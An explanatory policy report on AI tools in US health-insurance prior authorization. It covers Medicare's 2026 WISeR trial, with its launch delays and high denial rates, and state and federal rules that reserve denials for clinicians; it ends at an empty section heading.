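# Human Review of AI Prior-Authorization Systems in Early Deployment

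## How prior authorization works and where AI enters it

Prior authorization is the process by which a health payer decides whether to cover a service before the patient receives it. In the United States, private insurers use it, as do the public programs Medicare, which covers people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. It is one form of utilization review, which payers use to check whether care meets their coverage rules. Utilization review also includes concurrent review, which happens during treatment, and retrospective review, which happens afterwards, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF.

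Payers use prior authorization, mostly for expensive care, to avoid paying for care of little value. It also creates paperwork for doctors, makes patients wait, and sometimes leads to a patient being refused care they needed. About 99% of people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that contract with Medicare, need prior authorization for at least some services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Hospital stays and chemotherapy are typical examples. Software has played a part in these decisions for years, but newer tools can predict a decision from past ones, or review a medical record and write out reasons.

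### Medical necessity and the written criteria

A payer covers a service only if it is medically necessary. The phrase in Medicare's statute is "reasonable and necessary", and private contracts use similar language. The standard is whether the individual patient, given their history, needs the service. Whether the plan covers that kind of service at all is a separate, administrative question that a clerk or a simple program can usually settle.

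Reviewers could easily disagree about a phrase that broad, so payers use written criteria. For traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issues national coverage policies and its regional contractors issue local ones. Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow the same criteria since the 2024 plan year. KFF explains that these plans may use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or establish medical necessity, and that they may consider additional information where Medicare's criteria are incomplete. Commercial insurers write their own medical policies or license criteria from specialist publishers.

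### One request, from order to appeal

For example, a 70-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan might have a pinched spinal nerve that sends pain down one leg. Her doctor orders an epidural steroid injection, which puts anti-inflammatory medicine into the space around the spinal nerves. The approval criteria might require signs of nerve compression and at least four weeks of physical therapy without relief. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) simulate the route such a request takes, guided by a handbook they developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. Their sequence of steps is a useful outline of the process.

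Prior authorization begins in the doctor's office, where staff check the patient's coverage, collect the evidence (visit notes, the MRI report, the therapist's records) and send it with a form. Language models can now do much of this. Some draft the visit note from the conversation in the examining room. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes others that pull facts from the medical record, write the explanation of medical necessity and check the packet for gaps. From January 1, 2027, many payers must run a direct software connection through which a doctor's system can look up the required documents, send the request and receive the answer. Few payers were ready in November, and most were struggling to connect their IT systems, according to *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath,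 2026).

The payer's first step is intake, when staff or software identify the patient, match the papers to the member's file and enter the details. Insurers described AI tools for this in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a survey by NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Even a clerical error at intake can decide the case. If the software misses the page with the therapist's notes, later reviewers will think the patient never tried therapy.

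The file is then compared with the criteria. If it clearly meets every criterion, some payers let software approve the request without human review. One insurer told the NAIC about a model that can only approve a request or send it to a person for normal review.

A request that does not clear this step goes to a nurse, who checks the file against the same criteria. The nurse may work from the original pages or from extracts and summaries that software has prepared, and either approves the request or refers it to a physician, the payer's medical director. For example, the nurse would refer a case if the record showed two weeks of therapy but the criteria required four. The medical director can approve the request, deny it or approve part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, though software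 may already have proposed the decision and drafted the rationale.

The payer then sends its decision, often in a letter that software helped write. CMS's *Prior Authorization API* lists the three answers a payer will be able to send over the new electronic connection: an approval with its end date, a denial with a specific reason, or a request for more information. Payers must already give a specific reason for a denial, which lets the doctor's office see what to fix.

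If the payer denies the request because the patient has had too little therapy, the doctor can ask for a peer-to-peer call with a physician at the payer and explain that the patient did two more weeks of exercises at home. The office can also resubmit the request with the missing notes, or the patient or doctor can appeal, which obliges the plan to reconsider. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case passes automatically to an independent reviewer, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Some software tools estimate which denials an appeal would overturn, and language models draft appeal letters for doctors and patients. Doctors and patients appeal only a small share of denials, but they win most of those appeals in Medicare Advantage.

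Chen and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could handle such cases on their own. The agents worked with 20 simulated applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents, and failing any check meant failing the whole task. The best agent completed 28% of all tasks, some of which involved patient outreach, and 41% of those on the payer's side. When the test combined the doctor's and payer's sides, the best prior-authorization agents completed no tasks. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they suggest that the difficulty lies in long chains of rules and irreversible handoffs. Most of the uses that insurers described to NAIC are narrower, with software handling one step at a time.

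### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

A fixed-rule program applies conditions that a person wrote. For example, it might approve a request if the diagnosis is on a list and the claims show four weeks of therapy, and otherwise send the case to a nurse. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone who disputes the answer can find the rule that produced it. KFF notes in its brief on regulation that decision trees like this have long generated approvals.

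Developers fit a predictive model to many past cases, each with its facts and outcome, rather than giving it a list of criteria. The model then gives a new case a score, such as a 90% chance of approval. The score reflects how similar cases turned out, not whether the patient meets the criteria, and it comes with little explanation. Mello and colleagues raise the problem that a doctor who wants to contest a denial based on such a score has no reasoning to dispute.

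Language models can find a therapist's note in a long chart, summarize the patient's history, compare it with the written policy and draft a rationale. They can also omit an important passage or state something that is not in the record, and the prose reads just as smoothly when they do. A single product may use a language model to extract the facts, a predictive model to score them and a fixed rule to route the case.

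A predictive model trained on an insurer's past decisions can repeat the insurer's mistakes. Suppose that reviewers wrongly denied 800 of 1,000 requests for injections from patients who did their therapy at home, because no clinic had billed for it, although the written policy accepted home exercise. A model trained on those files will give the next patient of this kind roughly an 80% chance of denial. Testing the model on other files from the same years may not expose the problem, because the decisions used as correct answers contain the same mistake, and the model will score well where it repeats it.

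Appeals correct only some of these wrongful denials. If one in ten of the 800 patients appealed and every appeal succeeded, 720 wrongful denials would still be recorded as correct decisions in the training data. Mello and colleagues warn that AI can entrench such errors and that training data may lag behind changes in coverage policy. Restricting the model to approvals helps because it then can't deny anyone, but patients who exercised at home would still be sent to the slower queue more often than they should be. A better remedy is to train and test the model on cases that clinicians have decided again using the criteria, although this costs more than using existing files.

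### Wrongful denial, wrongful approval and delay

A wrongful denial is the denial of a request that met the coverage rules on the facts available to the payer. The patient bears most of the harm. She goes without the injection, pays for it herself, or waits while her doctor's staff contest the denial. If the office never sent the therapy notes, the denial may be correct on the file even though the patient qualified. She is no better off, but the problem needs fixing in the doctor's office rather than in the payer's review.

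A wrongful approval is the approval of a request that did not meet the rules. The payer bears the cost and passes it on to the people who pay premiums and taxes. The patient may also be harmed, since a needless procedure carries risks. The costs can be substantial. KFF reports that prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, although that figure does not show how many of the forgone trips patients needed.

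Delay harms patients even when the final answer is right. For the woman with the pinched nerve, an approval after three weeks means three more weeks of pain. Since January 2026, the final rule on prior authorization from CMS (2024) has required payers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard requests within seven calendar days. Payers must answer sooner if the patient's condition requires it, and a state may set a shorter limit for urgent requests, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

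These deadlines apply to Medicare Advantage plans and to Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, including the managed-care companies that run much of those two programs. Insurers on the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace instead keep an older limit of 15 days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. The rule does not cover employer plans, traditional Medicare, or requests for drugs, although CMS (2026) has proposed adding drug requests for the payers that the rule covers.

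Insurers were already answering the typical request well within the new limits. KFF analyzed the largest insurers' figures and found that the median answer took about one day in 2025, when Medicare Advantage plans still had 14 days for a standard request. But the median doesn't show how long the slow cases took. In a July 2025 KFF poll, nearly a quarter of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or drug in the previous two years. The requests most likely to run up against a deadline are presumably those that need a nurse and then a physician, and rushing those does the most harm.

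Making a payer's software more lenient reduces wrongful denials and delays but increases wrongful approvals, and making it stricter does the reverse. To reduce all of these failures at once, the payer needs better evidence or better judgment.

### The number of decisions and the spread of AI

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior-authorization requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. KFF found that denial rates ranged from 4.2% at Elevance to 12.8% at UnitedHealth. At this volume, one percentage point in the denial rate is about 528,000 requests a year. Traditional Medicare, which requires authorization for far fewer services, completed 628,243 reviews in fiscal 2024 and denied 22.9%.

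Insurers did not have to publish counts for 2025, so only percentages are available, not national totals. KFF calculated an average denial rate of 12% for standard requests among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, weighted by enrollment. This is not directly comparable with the 2024 figure of 7.7%, which is a share of all requests. Weighting by enrollment gives more influence to insurers that handle fewer requests per member, such as UnitedHealth, and these insurers tend to deny more of them. The number of requests may also be changing. Major insurers said they had cut 11% of prior authorizations by April 2026, Healthcare Dive reported.

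It is much less clear how many of these decisions involve AI. The best source is the NAIC survey, which went to 93 mostly large insurers in 16 states, with answers due in January 2025. Of those insurers, 78 (84%) used AI somewhere in their health insurance business. NAIC defined AI broadly enough to include some long-established statistical models, and it asked about individual, employer and student policies, not Medicare Advantage.

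Mello and colleagues put insurers' use of AI for prior authorization at 37%. They do not state the base, but 29 insurers in the individual market had an AI tool for approvals in production, and 29 out of 78 would match that figure. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memorandum from the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the survey work, gives 29%, apparently as a share of the insurers that had or planned AI in that area. Both figures are nearly two years old.

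In the survey, 52 of 76 insurers in the individual market were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and only 9 to review them for denial. Four of those nine had a denial tool in production. These figures are self-reported, and the two uses are not clearly separate. An insurer that reported no AI use for denials may still have software that summarizes the patient's chart, and a physician may deny the request after reading little besides the summary.

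## Early deployment and the first year of Medicare's AI trial

An AI system for prior authorization is in early deployment until its software is complete and tested, an organization is able to run it, and its error rate has been measured in the setting where the payer uses it. A payer can meet one or two of these conditions without meeting all three.

The software is incomplete if it lacks a feature the process needs, or if nobody has sent test requests through the whole chain, from the doctor's office to the decision letter. The organization is unready if it lacks the people and connections needed to use the software, such as staff to enter faxed requests, clinicians who know the services, and a link to the contractor that pays the claims. The error rate is unmeasured if nobody independent of the tool has checked a sample of its decisions, both approvals and denials, against the coverage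 rules.

A high error rate can be harder to notice than incomplete software or an unprepared organization, which tend to be obvious because portals don't open and letters don't arrive. A system could answer every request within a day and still deny one in ten of the patients who qualify, and because few people appeal, hardly anyone outside would notice. Early deployment therefore has no fixed length. It may end for one service while continuing for another, and it at least partly restarts whenever the payer adds a service or replaces the model.

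### A mature tool in a new setting

Medicare's WISeR trial, which began in January 2026, shows the limits of experience gained elsewhere. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) called for companies that already managed prior authorization for other payers, including Medicare Advantage plans. The written criteria should have been familiar to them, since Medicare Advantage plans must follow Medicare's own. But the requests would come from doctors who had rarely needed prior authorization from traditional Medicare, and the companies had to accept them by phone, fax and mail as well as through a portal. Local policies also vary by region, and CMS lists three for epidural steroid injections alone.

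Differences like these can change a tool's error rate even when the tool stays the same. Suppose a tool wrongly proposes denial for 4% of qualifying requests when the therapy history has its own page in the file, and for 20% when the doctor mentions the therapy only in passing in a long visit note. At a Medicare Advantage plan whose doctors have learned to put the history on its own page, 90% of qualifying requests might include that page, and the tool would be wrong on 5.6% of all qualifying requests (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%). If only half of the qualifying requests in traditional Medicare include one, the same tool would be wrong on 12%.

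CMS acknowledged before the launch that the evidence for using such technology was "nascent". It cited a Massachusetts insurer that had processed 88% of hip and knee requests in real time, which is a measure of speed. It also cited a model that closely matched physicians' recommendations on surgery for a narrowed spinal canal, but agreeing with physicians about whether to operate doesn't show that a model can judge whether Medicare's criteria cover the operation. Neither result gives an error rate for the services in the trial. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center say that many private insurers already use AI for these decisions, but that little is known about its accuracy.

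### The design of WISeR

On January 1, 2026, WISeR introduced prior authorization for 13 services in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run it through 2031. The services include epidural steroid injections, fusion of the neck vertebrae, cement injections for spinal fractures, several implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes, which are products that doctors apply to chronic wounds. CMS had planned to include 15 services but postponed two.

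CMS looked for services with a reputation for waste or fraud that had published coverage criteria, that other payers already reviewed in advance, and that were costly or common enough to justify the effort. To limit the harm from delay, it preferred elective procedures that are not usually the first treatment a patient tries, and it avoided courses of care with many linked requests, such as cancer treatment. It also chose some services because software could affirm requests for them with little manual review. Among other requirements, the states had to offer a fair comparison with other states under the same regional Medicare contractor, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

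About 207,500 of the 6.4 million people in traditional Medicare in the six states received one of these services in 2024. KFF found that skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds, accounted for 83% of national spending on the services, but that 86% of the patients received orthopedic pain treatments such as epidural injections. Most of the people waiting for a prior-authorization decision would therefore be pain patients. CMS also cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide on the day WISeR began and expects that change to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%, so prior authorization may save much less than the 2024 figures suggest.

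A different private company reviews the requests in each of the six states. Courthouse News names the companies as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Genzeon covers New Jersey, Innovaccer covers Ohio, Virtix covers Washington and Zyter covers Arizona, which leaves Texas and Oklahoma to Cohere and Humata. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim.

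A doctor can send the request to the company or to the regional contractor, which forwards it. The doctor can also treat the patient without asking, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes these three routes. Asking first is therefore optional, but a doctor who doesn't may wait weeks or months to learn whether Medicare will pay.

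The companies may let software affirm a request, but CMS requires a human clinician with expertise in the service to review every non-affirmation. After a non-affirmation, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask for a peer-to-peer call. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and billed for it and Medicare has denied the claim, so resubmission is the only practical remedy for a patient who cannot risk having to pay the bill.

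CMS also planned to audit the companies' decisions against Medicare's criteria and to pay a company less if it made many improper decisions. It said it would track resubmissions and appeals, survey doctors and patients, and might look for signs of unmet need, such as more surgery or new prescriptions for pain drugs among patients who had not received an injection. If a company broke the rules, CMS could demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or end the agreement. The audits are the part of this design that could supply an error rate, if they cover approvals as well as denials and CMS publishes the results.

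### The launch

Much of what outsiders know about the launch comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the program, sued CMS for its records in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presented about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presented a second release of more than 800 pages in October. EFF chose which passages to highlight, but most of the documents come from CMS, its contractors and the companies.

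The clearest case of incomplete software was in Ohio. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would start with software that lacked some functions and was not fully tested. It blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and a lack of time for end-to-end tests with doctors' offices. It would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Since CMS would not delay the start, Innovaccer wrote, "auto-affirming is the only path available", according to EFF. Some features were still unfinished in April.

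Approving everything is a good fallback in that it avoids wrongful denials and Medicare pays for roughly what it would have paid for in 2025, but every wrongful approval goes through. It also helps only if the approval reaches the doctor. Innovaccer's portal was due to open on January 5. CMS extended the deadline to February 5, but wrote on February 20 that the portal had missed that date too. In March, a respondent to a feedback survey about Innovaccer described cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number, while patients' surgeries had to be canceled. It isn't clear how long Innovaccer followed its plan, or whether it approved every request.

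In New Jersey and Arizona, the problems were more organizational. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company had agreed to issue an initial decision within three days. On February 27, eight weeks into the program, CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients in Arizona. CMS's letters to both companies appear in Hanson's November Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A status report that EFF obtained mentions one request, in a state EFF does not name, that had gone unanswered for 83 days despite a 72-hour limit.

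A different concern arose in Washington, where CMS told Virtix on March 17 that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters, and that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. According to a March 30 status report, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix denied more requests than it approved. EFF reports that CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix, and Hanson reports that CMS demanded one from Innovaccer.

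A denial rate above 50% is very high compared with 7.7% in Medicare Advantage and 22.9% in traditional Medicare's older prior-authorization programs. The older programs are probably the better comparison because CMS chose their services, like those in WISeR, on suspicion of overuse. The denial rate doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. Doctors who were new to the process may have left out required documents, in which case many denials were correct given what was submitted. The 20,000 figure is also a count of requests rather than patients, so a doctor who resubmitted one patient's request twice without success could account for three of them.

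Medicare has responded to comparisons with Medicare Advantage by saying that the trial is still new. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, director of the CMS Innovation Center, said he would expect "some variation" from Medicare Advantage at the outset. The article also reports an expectation that approval rates will improve as doctors learn what to send. That is plausible, but approval rates would also rise if doctors stopped sending requests they expected to be denied, including some that qualified.

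### Delays in the clinic

The most detailed account of the effect on patients comes from Washington State, where the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. The results appear in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the program. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. The longer figure is a rough measure, because the report describes it in one place as the wait for approval and in another as the time until the procedure was complete. In the University of Washington's hospitals, answers took 15 to 20 days on average for both urgent and standard requests, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural injections.

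One patient in the report, Michael Edgerly, is a 78-year-old retired mailman with scoliosis and severe back pain. Medicare had previously covered his epidural injections without much delay. Virtix denied his request on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after his doctor first applied. While he waited, he could not drive or leave the house, and he was turned away when he tried to pay for the injection himself. After the injection, he could walk again. The report does not explain the denial or what changed before the approval.

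Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who for several years had driven two and a half hours each way, every quarter, for an epidural. In February he arrived to learn that he now needed approval first, so he drove home and came back about a month later, spending a total of 10 hours on the road. He made the extra trip because he learned of the new requirement too late, and he would have had to make it even if the company had approved his request at once.

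The companies blamed most of the trouble on a rushed start. According to Hanson, Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said that it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter said that it had joined about a month after the others, that its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process", and that it was meeting its deadlines by February 28. The records contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer to CMS's letters. Virtix Health says on its website, in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, that it checks each patient's documents against Medicare's criteria and joined the trial to do the work with "speed, accuracy, and respect for everyone involved".

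Medicare's defenders can fairly point out that much of this was not the fault of AI. PYMNTS attributes some of the delays to the Ohio portal and billing mismatches in Arizona, and Zyter's distinction between technical problems and clinical review may be accurate. But the source of a delay matters little to a patient, and CMS had made the companies responsible for both the AI and the administrative processing.

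### What clinician review could have caught

Throughout these months, a rule required a clinician to review every non-affirmation after a person or software had proposed it and before the company issued it. Most of the recorded failures happened at other points in the process.

Because the rule has clinicians review denials, it could not have detected a wrongful approval in Ohio, where the system approved everything. It also could not get the letters out in New Jersey and Arizona. Even if a physician had decided all 459 New Jersey cases correctly, the doctors' offices would still have been waiting. The rule's effect on the 83-day request is less certain because EFF does not say where the request was stuck. If it was waiting for a clinician, the rule contributed to the delay, and requiring more review without hiring more reviewers would have made the delay worse.

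Simpler checks that don't require a medical license would have worked better for these failures. A company can send test requests through the whole system before it opens, and it can count its open requests by age every day. In New Jersey, the oldest cases in CMS's letter would have been overdue by about January 17, nearly three weeks before the agency wrote. A daily count would have revealed the backlog while it was still small.

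The Washington record is the most troubling because clinician review could have caught wrongful denials there. If the software overlooked a page of therapy notes or applied a criterion that Medicare does not have, a clinician who read the file should have noticed. Virtix still denied more than half of its requests with the rule in force. Perhaps its clinicians examined the files and most of the requests did fail the criteria, or perhaps they approved the proposed denials without much examination. The blank and incomplete letters suggest weak checks somewhere before mailing, but they are consistent with either explanation, because a correct decision can still be sent in a defective letter. To find out which explanation is right, CMS would need an independent clinician to decide a sample of the same cases again.

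### What nobody has published

EFF asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or invented content. Its inventory of the records lists a guide to the audits and contracts for an evaluation, but no audit results. The inventory describes how the software works, including its training data, as largely unknown. No audit findings or official evaluation appear to be public elsewhere. If 5% of the 20,000 denials were wrongful, that would be 1,000 denials, and 30% would be 6,000. CMS has released nothing that helps show which figure is closer to the truth. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked the agency for more data, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

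The harm to individual patients is nearly as unclear. Edgerly's case and the comments in the Ohio survey show that some people suffered, but not how many. One survey respondent described three patients crying at the bedside while they waited for spinal fracture treatment. As Hanson notes, CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

The first outside study appeared in November as a research letter in JAMA. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarizes it. The researchers used electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026 to compare the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months of the trial, patients in those states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services they studied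 was nearly 20% lower. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

About 15 of every 100 injections that doctors would otherwise have given did not happen in that period. Some of those patients may not have met the criteria, which is the result CMS wanted. Others may have qualified but been denied, or may still have been waiting in June. Some doctors may have stopped requesting approval. The narrowing after March could reflect a clearing backlog or doctors learning the paperwork, and the study cannot separate the two. Its lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

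CMS's earlier evaluation of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips looked at emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths, and found no adverse effect. Looking at the same outcomes would detect serious harm from WISeR, but could easily miss a patient who spends seven weeks at home in pain and never goes to a hospital. WISeR's planned checks on pain prescriptions and later surgery are more likely to be informative.

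### The political status

Congress has tried several times to stop the trial. The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to bar spending on it, but the spending law passed in February 2026 left out the ban. On May 12, GAO concluded that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO disagreed because the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare pays their claims. The decision addressed only procedure and did not assess the quality of the reviews. The program continued.

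Opponents then turned to the law that lets Congress cancel a rule by resolution. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) records that the motion to take up such a resolution failed by 46 votes to 50 on July 16. Although the vote followed party lines, opposition to the trial is not entirely partisan. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had again approved a bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running.

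The temporary law expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could still end the trial. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. If WISeR survives, CMS may add companies, regions and services. A planning document from June 2025 lists candidates including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans, some of which would need faster answers than anything in the first year. The companies would start reviewing each service without a measured error rate and with less time to correct mistakes.

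## Why software may approve but only a clinician may deny

WISeR lets software affirm a request on its own but requires a clinician to review every non-affirmation. Many other US regulators have adopted the same rule for decisions about medical necessity, and payers often follow it even where the law is unclear. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, found that states and health plans with automated decisions consistently described tools that either approve a request or refer it to a clinician.

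### The argument for the rule

The argument for leaving denials to clinicians starts with the patient, who may go without care if an insurer wrongly denies a request. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence in prior authorization review* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) describes denials that delayed urgent treatment, drained family savings and worsened the health of people already in decline.

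Patients seldom appeal, so most of these mistakes stay hidden. Josh Becker, the state senator who sponsored California's law, cited KFF data showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025). A claim is usually a bill for care the patient has already had, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often patients appeal prior-authorization denials.

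A wrongful approval, by contrast, mostly costs money. Most requests are also approved, including about 92% of those in Medicare Advantage in 2024. If clinicians had examined only the denied requests, they would have reviewed roughly one file in 13, and the other patients could have had their answers much sooner. MACPAC cites a UnitedHealth report that the median approval time for some automated requests was 29 seconds, whereas federal rules allow seven days for a standard request.

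This reasoning also depends on error rates. Suppose a payer receives 1,000 requests, proposes to deny 80, and has enough physicians to examine 80 files closely. If 20% of the proposed denials and 5% of the approvals are wrong, examining the denials would uncover 16 mistakes and examining 80 approvals would uncover about four. If only 2% of the denials are wrong, examining them would uncover one or two. Denials might still deserve more attention because each mistake does more harm, but the payer cannot know how much more attention they deserve until it has measured both error rates.

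Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington State's law, gave a different reason for letting only physicians deny care: "they've taken an oath to do no harm" (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). The oath does little to protect patients if the physician does not read the file, and it applies equally to approving a harmful operation.

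Accountability is a better reason. In California, the payer's letter to the doctor must give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for the denial, so the doctor can dispute it with that person. Requiring a clinician also makes a denial more work to issue than an approval, which may discourage denials on weak grounds.

### Wrongful approvals and waiting

The claim that a wrongful approval mostly costs money is reasonable for a back brace, but not for surgery. Unnecessary surgery to fuse neck vertebrae exposes the patient to the risks of anesthesia and infection, and the surgeon cannot simply undo the fusion. Nobody appeals an approval, so wrongful approvals may be even harder to discover than wrongful denials.

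Doctors' own software could make mistaken approvals more common. If a language model writes each request to match the payer's criteria, a tool that checks the request against those criteria will tend to approve it, even if the request overstates how much physical therapy the patient had.

On the other hand, an approval only commits the insurer to pay. The patient's own doctor has examined her and recommended the operation, and she can still refuse it. A denial overrides that doctor's recommendation, so it is reasonable to hold it to a higher standard. For risky procedures, the objection supports having clinicians check a sample of automatic approvals, but not necessarily every one.

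The high approval rate is also an average. In Washington, Virtix denied more WISeR requests than it approved, so a rule requiring clinician review only for denials still covered most of its decisions. Limiting review to denials saves clinicians the most time on services that payers nearly always approve, and payers could also consider dropping prior authorization for those services.

Software that cannot deny requests still affects which patients wait. Suppose that 920 of 1,000 patients qualify and that the software approves 700 of them in seconds. The other 300 requests go to staff, and 220 of those, or 73%, come from patients who qualify. Those 220 patients may wait days for the same approval.

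California and Maryland forbid software to "delay" care, but neither law defines the word. If sending a case to a nurse counted as delay, a tool that can only approve requests would break the law whenever it referred one. Regulators presumably do not read the laws that way. A limit on how long referred cases wait would be a more useful protection.

### Refusals that do not count as denials

A payer can also withhold care without formally denying it, most simply by asking for more documents. The request may be justified, but if the doctor's office never answers, the patient goes without treatment and no clinician has had to decide anything.

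Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), such requests can delay a decision. A plan has five business days to make a standard decision after it receives the information it reasonably needed and requested. If the information is late, the plan must tell the doctor and patient in writing what is missing and when it expects to decide. Once everything arrives, it has another five business days. The law allows a plan to request only information that is reasonably necessary, but software could just as easily send an unnecessary request.

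The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) sets tighter limits. An insurer must answer a standard electronic request within three calendar days, excluding holidays, and must ask for any missing information within one day. The three days still begin only with a request that contains the necessary information.

Administrative denials can also bypass clinician review. MACPAC describes a state whose system automatically denies incomplete requests and tells the doctor to resubmit them. This is sensible when a form lacks the patient's name. But if the software misses a page of a therapist's notes, it may classify a complete request as incomplete, and the patient receives a denial that no clinician has reviewed.

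A payer may also approve less than the doctor requested, such as seven days in a rehabilitation hospital instead of 14, or a cheaper drug. Federal rules for Medicaid managed care treat a smaller amount, shorter duration or narrower scope like a denial, so a person with appropriate expertise must decide. California also allows only a licensed professional to "deny or modify" a request.

Washington lets patients appeal if the insurer authorizes a less intensive service or a different drug. But its clinician requirement covers only denials. For modifications, the law requires only that AI not be the "sole means". Arizona's requirement applies to a "direct denial", which the new section does not define, so an insurer could argue that approving a shorter stay is not a direct denial.

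### Federal law

In February 2024, CMS wrote to Medicare Advantage plans to explain how its coverage rules apply to software. A health professional with relevant expertise already had to review these plans' medical-necessity denials. According to MACPAC, the letter lets plans use AI to help make a decision, but they must base it on the patient's own medical history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes. For example, if a model predicts that patients with a certain fracture usually leave a nursing home after 17 days, the plan may not end a patient's coverage on day 17 because of that prediction alone.

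The letter also bars plans from using AI to change the coverage criteria over time or to apply unpublished internal criteria. It recommends that plans make sure their tools do not introduce or worsen bias. CMS proposed binding rules on bias later in 2024, but the Trump administration did not finalize them, according to KFF.

Medicaid's rules are less clear. In managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a request or approve less than the doctor asked for. The wording implies a human but does not mention automation, and the people MACPAC interviewed did not consider it clear guidance on AI. Fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays doctors directly, has no equivalent requirement.

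On May 7, 2026, MACPAC's commissioners voted 17 to 0 for each of four recommendations on the subject:

- CMS should issue guidance that a person with appropriate expertise must "review and authorize" every full or partial denial in managed care, including those that software proposes, and that the decision must reflect the individual patient's needs.
- CMS should amend its regulations so that a person with such expertise must also make these decisions in fee-for-service Medicaid.
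- CMS should explain how states can use their existing reports and outside quality reviews to oversee plans' automation.
- States should change their contracts so that plans must disclose how they use automation, including how they test and supervise it.

The recommendations are not binding unless CMS and the states act on them. The first is also worded a little more loosely than the regulation it interprets. The regulation requires a person to make the decision, but under the recommendation's wording, a person could "review and authorize" a denial that software had effectively already made.

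The recommendations on disclosure may matter more in practice. No one MACPAC interviewed reported having developed measures of how well automated prior-authorization tools perform, and some said that a state might notice automation only if denial rates changed. One patient advocate described a coding error in a state's algorithm that led to denials for many people. Such an error can occur in a simple fixed-rule program, so a law limited to machine learning might not cover it.

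### What the states require

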